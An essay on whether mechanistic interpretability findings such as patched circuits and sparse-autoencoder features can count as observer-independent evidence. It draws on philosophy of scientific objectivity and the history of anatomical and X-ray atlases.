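# Whether mechanistic explanations of neural networks can be observer-independent evidence

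## How researchers explain a neural network from the inside

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that explains a neural network's behaviour by describing the computation inside it. Developers choose an architecture and a training procedure, but they do not specify how the network performs its task. Training determines this by adjusting millions or billions of numbers in the network. A mechanistic explanation describes which internal parts compute what and how they cause the output. The field took shape in work on image models in the late 2010s and now deals mostly with language models.

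The philosophers Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, compare this work to biology. In both fields, researchers look for patterns, divide a system into functional parts, locate the parts and manipulate them. One of their examples is CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text. CLIP classified an apple as a phone when the apple had a paper label reading "phone" stuck on it, an error that ordinary reliability testing had not predicted. Researchers found units inside the model that respond both to images and to written words, which made the error easy to explain and anticipate.

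Explanations of this kind are harder to use when they conflict. Suppose a company wants to deploy a language model for a sensitive purpose, and a regulator asks how the model produces a certain type of answer. Two competent analysts examine the same network with the same software. One reports that the behaviour arises in the early layers and the other in the late layers, and each can defend every setting they used. The regulator must then decide how much weight to give each report. Mahale (2026) built a study around this situation in *Explanation Multiplicity*, and "early layers" and "late layers" were the two most common answers. Published explanations have conflicted too. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory mechanisms for one behaviour. A third paper later showed that both were partly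 correct and that their methods had made them incomparable.

The regulator wants the reports for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. A mechanistic explanation can be part of that evidence. For example, it can support the claim that a model behaves well in tests because of a computation that will also operate outside them.

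Each analyst has delivered a finding, meaning a specific claim about a network's internals together with the method and data that produced it. The regulator needs to know whether a different analyst, with other defensible choices or other interests, would have reached the same finding.

### Weights, activations and components

A neural network is a long calculation. Its weights are numbers set during training, and they stay the same for every input. Its activations are the intermediate results for a particular input. A language model receives text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities.

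Nearly all current language models are transformers. At each token position, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, which its components read from and add their results to. Attention heads mostly carry information from one position to another, while MLP (multi-layer perceptron) blocks transform the information at a single position. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the stream at any layer therefore equals the initial representation of the text plus the sum of everything the components have written. Because the stream is a sum, researchers can ask what one component contributed.

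GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that is tiny by present standards, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Its 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks make 156 components, and Mahale counts 32,491 connections among them and the network's input and output. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections said to carry out a given behaviour. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) use "circuit" as an operational term for a sparse subset that recovers a substantial part of the network's performance on a task. Under this definition, what counts as a circuit depends on how the researcher represents the network as a graph, selects the connections and measures the recovery.

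### The indirect object task

The most studied circuit in a language model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the indirect object, "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, chose this task because a short procedure solves it: find the names so far, discard any that occurs twice, and output the remaining one. They wanted to know whether GPT-2 small does something similar.

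The researchers wrote 15 sentence templates and filled them with random names, places and objects. Their main measure was the logit difference, the score of the right name minus the score of the wrong one. Across 100,000 sentences, it averaged 3.56, and the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. The model's average probability for that name was only 49%, because many other words can follow "gave a drink to". *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), a later study of the same model and task, reports an accuracy of 79.7%, presumably because it defines success more strictly. Whether the model "can do" the task depends on how success is defined.

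### Activation patching

To find the responsible components, researchers intervene. Activation patching replaces a component's activity on one input with its activity on another, to see how the output changes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe a procedure of six steps, which looks like this for the sentence about Mary and John:

1. Choose two similar prompts that lead to different behaviour. The clean prompt is the original sentence. The corrupted prompt could be "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to", where no name repeats and nothing favours Mary.
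2. Choose a component, for example one attention head in a late layer.
3. Run the network on the clean prompt and save its activations.
4. Run the network on the corrupted prompt, but overwrite the chosen component's activations with the saved ones.
5. Measure how the output has changed.
6. Repeat for every component of interest.

The score is the output metric after patching minus the metric before. In the notation of Lan and colleagues,

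$$\Delta_F(k) = F\big(M^{(k)}_{\text{patched}}(x_{\text{corr}})\big) - F\big(M(x_{\text{corr}})\big)$$

where *M* is the network, *x*<sub>corr</sub> the corrupted prompt, *k* the patched component and *F* the metric, such as the logit difference between Mary and John. To take invented numbers, if the difference is 0.1 before the patch and 1.6 after it, the component scores 1.5. Researchers usually read a large score as a sign that the component contributes to the behaviour.

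Researchers can also patch in the opposite direction, from the corrupted prompt into the clean one. Patching in clean activity tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while patching in corrupted activity tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy example to show how much the results can differ. Suppose two components feed a third, which produces the answer only if both work. Restoring either one alone has no effect, so patching in clean activity misses both, but corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, so patching in corrupted activity finds them. If either component is enough by itself, the results reverse.

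Wang and colleagues mainly used the second direction. They copied activity from sentences with three random names into the original sentences, along one route through the network at a time, and looked for large drops in the logit difference. Working back from the output, they first found a few heads in the last layers that attend to a name and copy it, which they called name movers. They then looked for what influences the name movers and found four heads that shift the name movers' attention away from the repeated name. Further back, they found heads that detect the repetition. The full circuit has 26 attention heads in seven classes, and its three main classes match the three steps of the simple procedure.

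Two of the remaining classes fit the explanation less neatly. Heads in one class reduce the model's preference for the correct answer. Heads in the other do little until the researchers disable the name movers, and then perform the same function. With all the name movers disabled, the logit difference fell by only 5%.

Wang and colleagues tested the circuit's faithfulness, meaning how closely it matches what the network actually computes. They replaced the activity of every attention head outside the circuit with an average, and the circuit alone still reached 87% of the full network's logit difference. In a harder test, they removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full network, reasoning that the removals should affect both equally if the circuit is complete. A targeted search found removals that left the two logit differences as much as 3.09 apart, almost as large as the full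 network's original logit difference of 3.56. The circuit also leaves out the MLP blocks, although disabling all of them after the first layer makes the model fail at the task.

The explanation did lead to a successful prediction. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating the other name too should cause errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", and the model chose the wrong name 23% of the time. When the inserted sentence mentioned John instead, the error rate was 0.4%. They concede that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

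### Sparse autoencoders and their labels

Attention heads are convenient units to study because they are built into the architecture. Neurons, the individual numbers inside an MLP block, are built in too, but they are often hard to interpret individually. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A widely held hypothesis is that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions or patterns in a network's internal activity that they take to stand for something.

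A sparse autoencoder is a second, trained model that splits a network's activity into many features, few of them active at once. One half, the encoder, turns the activity **x** into a long list of feature strengths *f*<sub>i</sub>, most of them zero. The other half, the decoder, rebuilds the activity by adding up the feature directions **d**<sub>i</sub> in proportion to their strengths, plus a constant **b**:

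$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Training penalises both errors in the rebuilt activity and the total strength of the features. The second penalty pushes most features to zero. The researcher sets the weight of this penalty and the number of features. Bricken and colleagues concentrated on a version that split 512 neurons into 4,096 features, but trained others with 512 to 131,072 features. Anthropic's summary of this research, *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, compares the number of features to a knob that changes the resolution of the picture.

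One of the 4,096 features responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training data but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. No single neuron shows this pattern. Switching the feature off made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters, which is evidence that the model uses it. The decomposition is incomplete. When researchers replaced the layer's original activity with activity rebuilt from the features, the model kept 79% of the benefit that this layer normally brings to its predictions.

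The autoencoder produces features that have numbers but no names, so somebody has to read the texts on which a feature is active and say what they have in common. Bricken and colleagues had a blinded annotator, one of the paper's authors, score how interpretable features and neurons were, and wrote that they trusted no metric more than human judgment. The median neuron scored zero, meaning the annotator could not form a hypothesis about it.

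People cannot label millions of features by hand, so language models now do most of the labelling. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, show a model 40 short passages that activate a feature, with the active words marked, and ask it to describe the feature. The label for passages containing phrases like "circle back" and "forced to retreat" began "prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change". A model then receives only the label and must distinguish passages that activate the feature from passages that do not. The better it does, the higher the label scores. Labelling a million features this way costs about $200.

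The label a feature receives depends partly on which examples the labelling model sees. Paulo and colleagues found that the most strongly activating passages produce precise labels that miss weaker uses of the feature, while a sample from the whole range of activations can produce labels too vague to be informative. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses ten activating and ten non-activating texts, with an instruction to consider the words before the marked ones. Some features cannot be labelled from their inputs. Paulo and colleagues describe one that has no simple pattern in the texts that activate it but makes the model produce words related to reputation.

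### Where the analyst chooses

At every stage of this work someone has to make a decision that the network does not make for them.

| Choice | What the analyst decides | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Which ability to explain, and how narrowly to define it | Picking the right one of two names |
| Prompts | Which inputs represent the behaviour | 15 templates with random names |
| Corruption | What to put in place of the original activity | Activity from a sentence with other names; an average; zeros |
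| Metric | Which number stands for the output | Logit difference, probability, rank of the right answer |
| Threshold | How large an effect earns a place in the circuit | A circuit of ten connections, or of ten thousand |
| Decomposition | Which units to describe | Attention heads, neurons, 4,096 features, 131,072 features |
| Label | Which words to attach to a unit | "Name mover", "Arabic script" |

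Mahale calls one complete set of such choices a specification. Some choices that look like technicalities affect which components patching picks up. If the corrupted prompt contains three unrelated names, patching picks up every component involved in the task. If it keeps Mary and John in place and changes only which of them gives the drink, patching picks up the components that track who the recipient is and where that name appears. The metric also matters. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a component which adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability of that word by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) confirmed by experiment that different metrics and corruptions can lead to different interpretations. Labels carry assumptions too. Wang and colleagues named one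 class "induction heads" after heads known from earlier work, then noted that they do a different job in this circuit.

Few scientific subjects are as accessible as an artificial neural network. Anthropic notes that researchers studying one, unlike neuroscientists, can record every neuron at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and try any input. Anyone with the weights can read them all and repeat an intervention exactly. In Mahale's study, even the random seed only determined which prompts entered the sample. Developers may keep their weights secret, and nobody can run all possible inputs, but missing data is rarely why analysts disagree. The two analysts in front of the regulator could exchange files and reproduce each other's numbers, but they would still have to argue about whose settings were appropriate and whether the network has only one correct explanation.

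## What it means to call a finding objective

A regulator who asks the two analysts for an observer-independent finding could mean three different things. She may want the finding to describe a fact about the network that exists regardless of who examines it. She may want the finding to be the same whoever does the analysis. Or she may want it to be unaffected by the analyst's interests, such as hopes or fees. In *Objectivity and the Escape from Perspective*, the historian Lorraine Daston calls the usage of the word "objectivity" "hopelessly but revealingly confused" because it refers at once to metaphysics, methods and morals, which roughly match the regulator's three possible meanings.

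Each of them can come true while the other two fail, as three invented cases show.

A company sells a language model together with a script for checking how the model recognises names. By mistake, every corrupted prompt in the script is one word shorter than the clean prompt, so patching picks out an attention head that tracks position in the sentence. The script reports this head as the one that recognises names. Everyone who runs it gets the same wrong answer, to the last decimal. The company noticed the mistake but kept the script because the answer reassures customers.

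A finding can be true even if other observers cannot reproduce it and the finder's interests helped to shape it. Suppose a developer plants a sarcasm-detecting mechanism in a model and keeps its location secret. A consultant finds it by reading through activations, and finds it again when the developer moves it. Nobody else can do this, even with her notes. She also sells a monitoring product that works only if the model has such a mechanism, so she never considered any other explanation.

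A finding can be objective in the sense that the investigator was disinterested, but still be false and depend on which prompts were tested. Suppose a civil servant with no stake in the result tests a network on twenty prompts and reports that a behaviour arises in the early layers. A colleague tests twenty different prompts and concludes that it arises in the late layers, but the middle layers actually produce it.

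These failures call for different checks. Rerunning the company's script would only reproduce the artefact, and a declaration of interests would not have revealed the civil servant's error. Whether a finding "comes out the same" also depends on how the analyst words it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that separately trained sparse autoencoders can disagree about individual features while the subspaces those features span together stay reproducible. A claim about one feature would then fail a test that a claim about the subspace passes.

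### Objective products and objective processes

In *Objectivity in Science*, the philosopher Stephen John distinguishes two ways of understanding objectivity, as a feature of a product or of a process. A claim is objective in the first sense if it represents some part of the world as it really is, and not just as it appears to us. A process is objective if it more or less follows rules and is relatively immune to the characteristics of the people who carry it out.

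Philosophers of science have increasingly preferred the process view, partly for a practical reason. People consult experts when they cannot tell true claims from false ones themselves. If the regulator asks why she should believe a report and the analyst replies that it is objectively true, she has learned nothing. John compares this to answering "because it is really, really true". A description of the process would let her check whether the analyst followed it and whether it deserves her confidence.

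The process view can also account for things that depend on human decisions. John gives the example of the inflation rate, which nobody thinks is a fundamental part of the universe but which statisticians can measure more or less objectively. Circuits are similar because their boundaries depend on a metric and a threshold that researchers choose.

But a process can be impersonal and still useless. John imagines an examiner who follows the marking guidelines blindly, although she suspects that they are a poor guide to the candidates' ability. She is objective only in a procedural sense. John argues that when people call a scientific process objective, they usually mean that it also helps them represent the world well. The company's script fails this further requirement, and the regulator can find that out only if she can compare the script's answers with the network.

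### Douglas's eight senses

In *The Irreducible Complexity of Objectivity*, the philosopher Heather Douglas (2004) asks what a person could inspect before calling a result objective. She names three kinds of process: people's interactions with the world, an individual's reasoning, and the way a group arrives at a result. Within these she distinguishes eight senses of objectivity, all matters of degree. The interpretability examples are invented.

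| Process to inspect | Sense | What it requires | Example from interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction with the world | Manipulable | People can use the result reliably as a tool | Researchers use a feature from one study to steer the model in several later ones |
| Interaction with the world | Convergent | Independent methods lead to the same result | Patching and a separate analysis of the weights point to the same heads |
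| Individual reasoning | Detached | Wishes do not take the place of evidence | An analyst who hoped to find a name mover reports the data against it |
| Individual reasoning | Value-free | No values enter the reasoning at all | An analyst claims to have set a threshold without any view on which errors matter |
| Individual reasoning | Value-neutral | The reasoning takes a balanced position among reasonable values | A review weighs the cases for strict and lenient thresholds and settles between them |
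| Group process | Procedural | Anyone who carries out the process gets the same outcome | Ten people run one script on the same weights and get the same circuit |
| Group process | Concordant | Competent observers turn out to agree | Five annotators separately give a feature the same label |
| Group process | Interactive | People agree after criticising each other's work | The "early layers" and "late layers" analysts exchange data and argue until they agree |

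Douglas attaches a warning to nearly every sense of objectivity. Her model for manipulable objectivity is Ian Hacking's remark that scientists do not doubt electrons when they can use them to make images of other things. Such success shows that something is there, but it does not prove every theory about it. Biologists reliably manipulate a certain cell receptor without fully understanding its function. Similarly, a researcher who can make a model write Arabic by strengthening one feature has good reason to believe the feature is real, but less reason to believe that "Arabic script" fully describes it.

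Agreement between methods is stronger evidence when the methods are more independent. Douglas points out that a thermometer's Fahrenheit reading always matches its Celsius reading after conversion, so the match does not show that the thermometer works. An infrared scan is better evidence, even if it matches only approximately. Agreement between two output metrics computed from one patching run falls between these cases, probably closer to the first.

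Observers can agree and still be wrong, because they can share an illusion. Douglas considers agreement more impressive when observers use their own judgment than when a procedure constrains them, since they have more opportunity to disagree. The philosopher Helen Longino has argued that discussion can expose individual blind spots. However, a group of like-minded people may never notice the ones they share.

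Douglas would drop only the value-free sense of objectivity altogether. She accepts the point of detachment, that wanting a result is no evidence for it. But researchers can also use values legitimately, for example to decide which questions deserve study and which mistakes would be worse. Scientists learn to write papers in a formulaic style that hides these decisions, and she argues that this leaves the values in place while making them impossible for others to examine.

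Fixed rules do not solve this problem either, because whoever writes a rule must decide which inputs count and where the threshold lies. A script that keeps the ten strongest connections of a circuit, for example, applies somebody's opinion about how much detail is enough. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) reach a similar conclusion from within the field in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They cite the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob's saying that one can only interpret a network at a given scale of precision, and add that somebody must also choose the metric that defines precision. Someone who wants guarantees about a critical system needs more precision than someone who wants to steer a model roughly. In this respect, they think interpretability resembles climate science or public health more than theoretical physics.

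### Knowledge that depends on no human knower

The table has no row for knowledge that is independent of all human thought. Douglas leaves this sense out because nobody can tell whether a piece of knowledge has that independence. She rejects one possible sign, that a discovery surprises everyone, because people who had deceived themselves would be surprised too. Perhaps humans could compare their knowledge with that of non-human knowers, but until something like that happens, she argues, calling knowledge objective in this sense means either making an assumption that nobody can test or simply endorsing the knowledge.

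This sense is close to what many people mean by objectivity, and the philosopher Thomas Nagel gave it its best-known name, the "view from nowhere". In *The Limits of Objectivity* (Nagel, 1979), he explains how physics approached such a view in three steps:

1. People realise that their perceptions are effects of things on their bodies.
2. They realise that the properties behind these effects also act on other things, and could exist without causing any perceptions. The true nature of these properties therefore need not resemble the way they look or feel.
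3. They try to describe that nature without relying on any perceiver's point of view.

The description then no longer includes colours, smells or tastes. Creatures with very different senses could share the resulting physics, as long as they were rational and numerate.

An observer-independent description would be useful to a regulator with two conflicting reports. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* lists settling disagreements among the attractions of such a description, along with explanation, prediction and control, but adds that none of these strictly requires a view from nowhere. Settling disagreements also isn't enough to make a finding objective, because people could settle every disagreement by declaring the person of higher rank to be right.

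Nagel's position is less exposed to Douglas's objection than its name suggests. In *A Passion for the Beyond*, a review of Nagel's 1986 book, the philosopher Bernard Williams observed that objectivity for Nagel is a style of understanding, not a way in which some things exist. A person becomes more objective by stepping back and treating their earlier view as one more thing to explain. An analyst does this when she varies her metric to test whether her choice of it caused her result, and anyone can check whether she has done so. Douglas objects to the claim to have completed this process, and Nagel himself holds that any objective account must acknowledge that it is incomplete.

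Nagel also offers a realist reply. He calls it "verificationist dogmatism" to deny that people can form objective concepts they cannot yet apply. Physicists may define a new particle by its properties, then use those properties to design the experiment that first detects it. This is a good answer to anyone who concludes that there is no fact because nobody can check it, but Douglas does not conclude that. She believes the world exists independently of human knowers, and points out that this does not show that human knowledge of it is independent too. The missing sense can be added to her list once somebody finds a way to test for it.

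The particle example suggests how interpretability researchers could get part of the way to an objective finding. They can plant a mechanism in a network, as the developer did with sarcasm, and see whether a method finds it. The planted mechanism serves as ground truth because they know it without using the method. This makes the finding independent of the analyst, though not of every human, since a human chose what to plant. The test also leaves open whether the method works on mechanisms that arise on their own in training.

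A neural network's weights already come close to Nagel's third step, because they are numbers that any numerate creature could read, but by themselves they explain very little to anyone. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that an explanation has to compress what researchers observe into something a person can grasp, so the best explanation depends on what that person already understands and wants to do. They are still realists, and hold that a network that generalises contains an explanation of its own behaviour regardless of who studies it. On their view, a researcher's explanation is faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's intermediate activations.

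The philosopher John Searle argued that computation is a matter of syntax, meaning the manipulation of symbols, and that physical properties alone don't make something a symbol; an observer has to treat it as one. In a paper on Searle, Preston reconstructs the argument as implying that computation is observer-relative. If Searle is right, the claim "this attention head copies names" is true only relative to someone's interpretation of the network.

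An explanation that depends on an analyst's concepts can still be objectively true or false. In IAI's *Searle vs Lawson*, an exchange about truth, Searle accuses relativists of confusing two kinds of subjectivity. Pains are subjective in that they exist only when somebody feels them. A statement is subjective in another sense if its truth depends on the speaker, and the fact that every speaker has a point of view does not make every statement subjective in this way. Once two analysts agree on what counts as a name and as copying, an attention head either copies names or does not. If they disable the head, the output changes by the same amount whatever they call the operation.

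Douglas's remark about non-human knowers has also become less fanciful. *Mechanist* (2026) describes an AI system that forms hypotheses about the mechanisms inside other AI models, runs experiments and revises its conclusions. If it reached the same finding as a human team, that would be some evidence that the finding does not depend on one team's habits. But the system is much less independent of humans than the knowers Douglas had in mind, because humans set its goals and criteria for success, and its designers gave it a library of 32 methods of analysis.

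### Why one sense cannot stand in for another

No single sense of objectivity seems to guarantee the rest, so the regulator cannot demand just one and assume the others follow. Douglas counts 42 ways in which a sense from one group might reduce to a sense from another. She discusses only the most plausible, looking for situations in which one sense is present without the other. A perfectly detached scientist can still misrecord data or trust a bad instrument, so detachment does not guarantee convergence. Convergence does not require agreement between people, because one person working alone can achieve it by using several methods. A fixed procedure may embody extreme values, so it does not guarantee neutrality.

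She does see connections between the senses of objectivity. A published procedure makes its values easier to spot, and several people working on related problems are more likely to catch each other's errors. One sense may help with another in these ways, but anyone who relies on such a connection has to show that it worked in the case at hand.

Her argument leaves most of the 42 reductions unexamined, and she allows that some might succeed for people willing to make strong metaphysical assumptions. In *Defending a Risk Account of Scientific Objectivity*, Koskinen (2018) describes what the different senses of objectivity have in common without making such assumptions. She argues that calling something objective means that people can rely on it because someone has averted important risks of error that arise from human imperfections. Each sense of objectivity identifies such a risk or a strategy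 for averting one.

This explains why all eight belong together but does not merge them. Koskinen (2020), in *Objectivity in contexts*, says that the account cannot determine whether a given thing is objective, since it does not specify which risks matter or which strategies work. But the regulator can use it to ask a better question, namely which error a given procedure or agreement is supposed to prevent. Koskinen notes, for example, that strategies for screening out individual quirks do little against a bias that a whole research community shares. If all interpretability researchers used the company's faulty script, replacing one analyst with another would not help.

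### Procedure, agreement and trained judgment

Two remedies a regulator might consider clearly match kinds of objectivity in the table. A fixed procedure is meant to provide procedural objectivity. Agreement between observers counts as concordant objectivity if they reach the result separately and interactive objectivity if they reach it through criticism.

The table has no row for trained judgment. In a chapter of Padovani, Richardson and Tsou's *Objectivity in Science* (2015), the historian Peter Galison describes the expert with trained judgment as someone whose long and careful training enables them to recognise patterns, discount the artefacts of an apparatus and classify what remains. In their history of scientific images, Daston and Galison (2007) treat trained judgment as a rival of objectivity, not a variety of it. Douglas's scheme supports much the same conclusion. Its procedural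 sense is meant to eliminate individual judgment, while its concordant and interactive senses allow individual judgment but base objectivity on agreement among observers rather than on the skill of any one of them.

All the others still require judgment. Someone has to choose the procedure, decide who counts as a competent observer and decide whether two instruments are independent. The sociologist Harry Collins described a circle, explained in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that makes this hard to avoid. To know whether a result is correct, one must know whether the apparatus is reliable, and to know that, one must know whether it gives correct results. Collins and the physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin agree that no algorithm breaks this circle. Collins held that social factors and scientists' interests break it in practice. Franklin replied that scientists break it by reasoned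 judgment, calibrating the apparatus and ruling out possible errors.

Under Douglas's classification, an expert's reading can therefore count as objective only in another sense. Other readers might reach the same verdict without seeing hers, a method that does not rely on her judgment might confirm it, or engineers might use it to change the model's behaviour as she predicted. A record of correctly identifying planted mechanisms would also count in her favour, and the consultant who found the sarcasm detector twice has started to build one. Without one, the regulator could not distinguish her from an equally confident consultant who was wrong.

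## What scientific atlases show about idealised, mechanical and expert images

Scientists argued about how far to trust an expert's eye, much of it in atlases, long before anyone looked inside a neural network. A scientific atlas is a book of pictures, such as bones, plants or X-rays, that teaches people in a discipline what to look for. In *Objectivity*, Daston and Galison (2007) trace the ideals of truth-to-nature, mechanical objectivity and trained judgment through these books.

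Every atlas maker has to choose a specimen. No two human skeletons are alike, for example, so someone must decide which one will stand for the rest and whether to draw flaws such as a cracked rib. *The Image of Objectivity* (Daston and Galison, 1992) describes the resulting pictures as "working objects", manageable stand-ins for a part of nature that is too varied to study directly.

Interpretability researchers have a similar problem. A feature may be active on millions of words, but a person trying to learn what it responds to can read perhaps ten passages.

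### Correcting the specimen

Bernhard Albinus, professor of anatomy at Leiden, published an influential atlas of the skeleton and muscles in 1747. He cleaned and reassembled a skeleton and checked the position of its bones against a very thin, naked man standing beside it. To keep the drawings accurate, Albinus set up two grids between the artist and the skeleton and had the artist copy the view square by square.

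The finished plates, however, show a corrected version of that skeleton. Albinus had chosen a male skeleton of middle height without any deformity, and where he still found it imperfect, he corrected it in the drawing. He considered this accurate because he wanted to show the perfect human skeleton, which might not exist in any single body.

Truth-to-nature is the ideal of showing the type behind variable specimens. It guarded against accidents, including those of observation. Goethe, who looked for the archetypes of plants and animals, warned that what an observer sees on one occasion depends on his mood, the light and the weather. He therefore thought distilling a type from many observations made the result less subjective.

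The drawback was that readers could not tell which features came from the specimen and which the anatomist had added. His taste also became part of the standard. Albinus assumed that a perfect skeleton was male. His follower Samuel Soemmerring later constructed an ideal female skeleton, which Daston and Galison consider laden with ideology.

### Photographs and splashing drops

From the middle of the nineteenth century, many scientists came to see such corrections as a vice. Atlas makers had already supervised their artists closely, and now they began to distrust themselves as well. The French physiologist Étienne-Jules Marey used instruments that recorded the pulse, breathing and muscle contractions as curves, and in 1878 he praised these curves as the "language of the phenomena themselves". The new ideal was that a machine or a fixed routine should produce the image, so that nobody's judgment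 affected it. Daston and Galison call this ideal mechanical objectivity.

Scientists could follow this ideal even when drawing by hand. Galison gives the example of Otto Funke, a Leipzig physiologist who drew crystals as they appeared through his microscope in the 1850s. Funke knew that the yellowish edges and bent corners came from the lens and the sample, but he drew them anyway.

Daston and Galison (2007) open their book with the British physicist Arthur Worthington, who from 1875 studied what happens when a drop of mercury or milk hits a surface. He couldn't see the stages separately in ordinary light, because the image of one stage is still on the eye when the next arrives. Worthington explained in his 1894 lecture *The Splash of a Drop* that he let each drop fall in partial darkness and lit it with one electric spark, which a falling ivory ball triggered at a chosen moment. He drew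 the image that remained on his eye, then released another drop, delayed the spark by about a thousandth of a second and drew the next stage.

Worthington's published drawings showed symmetrical splashes. When he managed to photograph splashes in 1894, the photographs showed irregular ones. He went back to his original drawings and found many irregular splashes there too, none of which he had published in almost twenty years. He had left them out because the same irregularity never occurred twice. The Public Domain Review's *The Splash of a Drop (1895)* quotes his explanation that the observer's mind fills with an ideal "Auto-Splash", "whose perfection may never be actually realized".

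Besides leaving out drawings, Worthington misjudged at least one splash as he watched it. He had viewed some splashes with the naked eye while a camera photographed them. He noted one as quite regular, but the photograph showed that it was not regular at all.

The idealised splash still had some value. Worthington explained the rays of a splash by surface tension, which makes a ring of liquid unstable, and it tends to break up into evenly spaced drops. He demonstrated this to his audience by releasing a ring of mercury from a circular groove. Such a law is probably easier to find in tidy drawings than in photographs of lopsided splashes. The photographs refuted the belief that individual splashes look like the drawings, not the explanation by surface tension.

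Mechanical objectivity guarded against this kind of wishful seeing, and some scientists accepted serious flaws in their images to achieve it. Erwin Christeller, who published an atlas of healthy and diseased organs in 1927, advised his colleagues to hand over their specimens for "purely mechanical" reproduction rather than draw them themselves. He accepted crude colours and left the frayed edges of his tissue sections in the pictures to show the limits of the technique. He admitted that drawings had many advantages, but considered photographs far superior as proof.

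Even Christeller did not manage to keep judgment out of his pictures. He chose the tissue, removed dust and crack lines from the pictures, and gave the printers detailed instructions. A photograph doesn't depend on an artist's drawing, but somebody still has to choose the specimen. The picture records the specimen's peculiarities along with the features it shares with others of its kind, and a beginner cannot tell from the picture which are which.

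### Learning to read X-rays and brain waves

Accidental features were especially hard to tell from typical ones in X-rays. Rudolf Grashey's German atlas of normal X-ray images went through six printings between 1905 and 1939. Grashey avoided retouching and marked the few places where he had added a contour. But he warned that some parts of the body leave no trace on an X-ray, that some shapes in the image match nothing an anatomist would find, and that contours can appear or vanish when the tube or the patient moves.

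A single image also could not show a doctor where normal variation ends and disease begins. Grashey therefore gave prominence to striking but harmless variants, which he compared to wanted posters. Doctors who had seen them would be less likely to diagnose an illness that was not there.

American surgeons also worried about X-rays because lawyers could show them to juries in malpractice suits. One doctor complained that lawyers would call anything resembling a photograph infallible, and that some judges and juries would believe them. Around 1900 the American Surgical Association unanimously advised its members to learn to read X-rays themselves.

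Frederic and Erna Gibbs were more optimistic about judgment in their 1941 atlas of electroencephalography, the recording of brain waves. They wanted to train readers to diagnose by eye "from subjective criteria". They recommended measurements wherever possible, but thought the most valuable instrument was a "seeing eye", which comes from complete familiarity with the material.

This approach, called trained judgment, guards against taking everything a machine produces at face value, including its artefacts. However, outsiders cannot easily retrace how the expert reached a verdict. An atlas can train readers, but finding out how often they are wrong requires testing them against known answers, as later studies of radiologists did.

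### Overlapping ideals

Told in this order, the history looks like three periods, and the obvious objection is that they are too neat. Much of the evidence for this objection comes from Daston and Galison themselves. William Cheselden had his artists draw bones with a camera obscura, a device that projects an image for tracing, as early as 1733. In 1774 the anatomist William Hunter published an atlas of the pregnant womb based on thirteen bodies, and claimed to show each object exactly as he had seen it. (He had, however, filled one womb with spirits to restore its shape, as nearly as he could guess.)

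Photographers sometimes tried to show types rather than individuals. In 1878 Francis Galton, the founder of eugenics, exposed a single photographic plate to the portraits of several criminals, hoping to produce an image of the typical criminal without any artist's bias. People in the nineteenth century often wanted to know who had made a photograph and how, rather than trusting it blindly. Truth-to-nature has also survived. According to a review of the book in American Scientist (2008), field guides still show a composite bird or plant because this helps people identify species.

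Daston and Galison never claimed that one ideal simply replaced another. Their 1992 article describes the chronology of the early atlases as a tendency, and in the preface to their book they write that new arrangements shaped this history more than breaks did. Galison later wrote that mechanical objectivity supplemented truth-to-nature without eliminating it, and he introduced his three-part summary with the word "oversimplifying". The objection is more damaging to those who use the scheme to argue that trained judgment is the best ideal because it is the latest.

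Daston and Galison's scheme is also limited to images. According to American Scientist, it leaves out statistical analysis, which other historians have shown was just as important in the pursuit of objectivity. Many interpretability findings are numbers, such as the score of an attention head in a patching experiment. The atlases are a better guide to the pictures and lists of examples that researchers use to show what a part of a network responds to than to these numbers.

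### An atlas of a neural network

*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) presents an atlas of InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories such as "fireboat" and "snorkel". The researchers ran a million images through the network and, for each image, recorded the activity of one layer at one randomly chosen position. An algorithm arranged the records on a plane so that similar ones lay close together. They then divided the plane into a grid and averaged the records in each cell. For each average, a computer generated a picture that would produce similar activity in the network.

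The result is a map with regions that look like fur, fruit, lettering or water. The pictures are idealised, since each represents an average rather than a photograph the network was given. The closest parallel is Galton's composite portraits, in which a mechanical process also produced the type.

The process left many decisions to people. A different sample of images would give a different map, and the grid size matters because averaging over large cells can hide important features. Carter and colleagues also tried grouping the records with standard clustering methods, which in theory might have been more robust, but rejected them because the pictures looked "subjectively worse" and were harder to interpret. Albinus also judged his images by their appearance, and wanted every part of his skeleton to please the eye.

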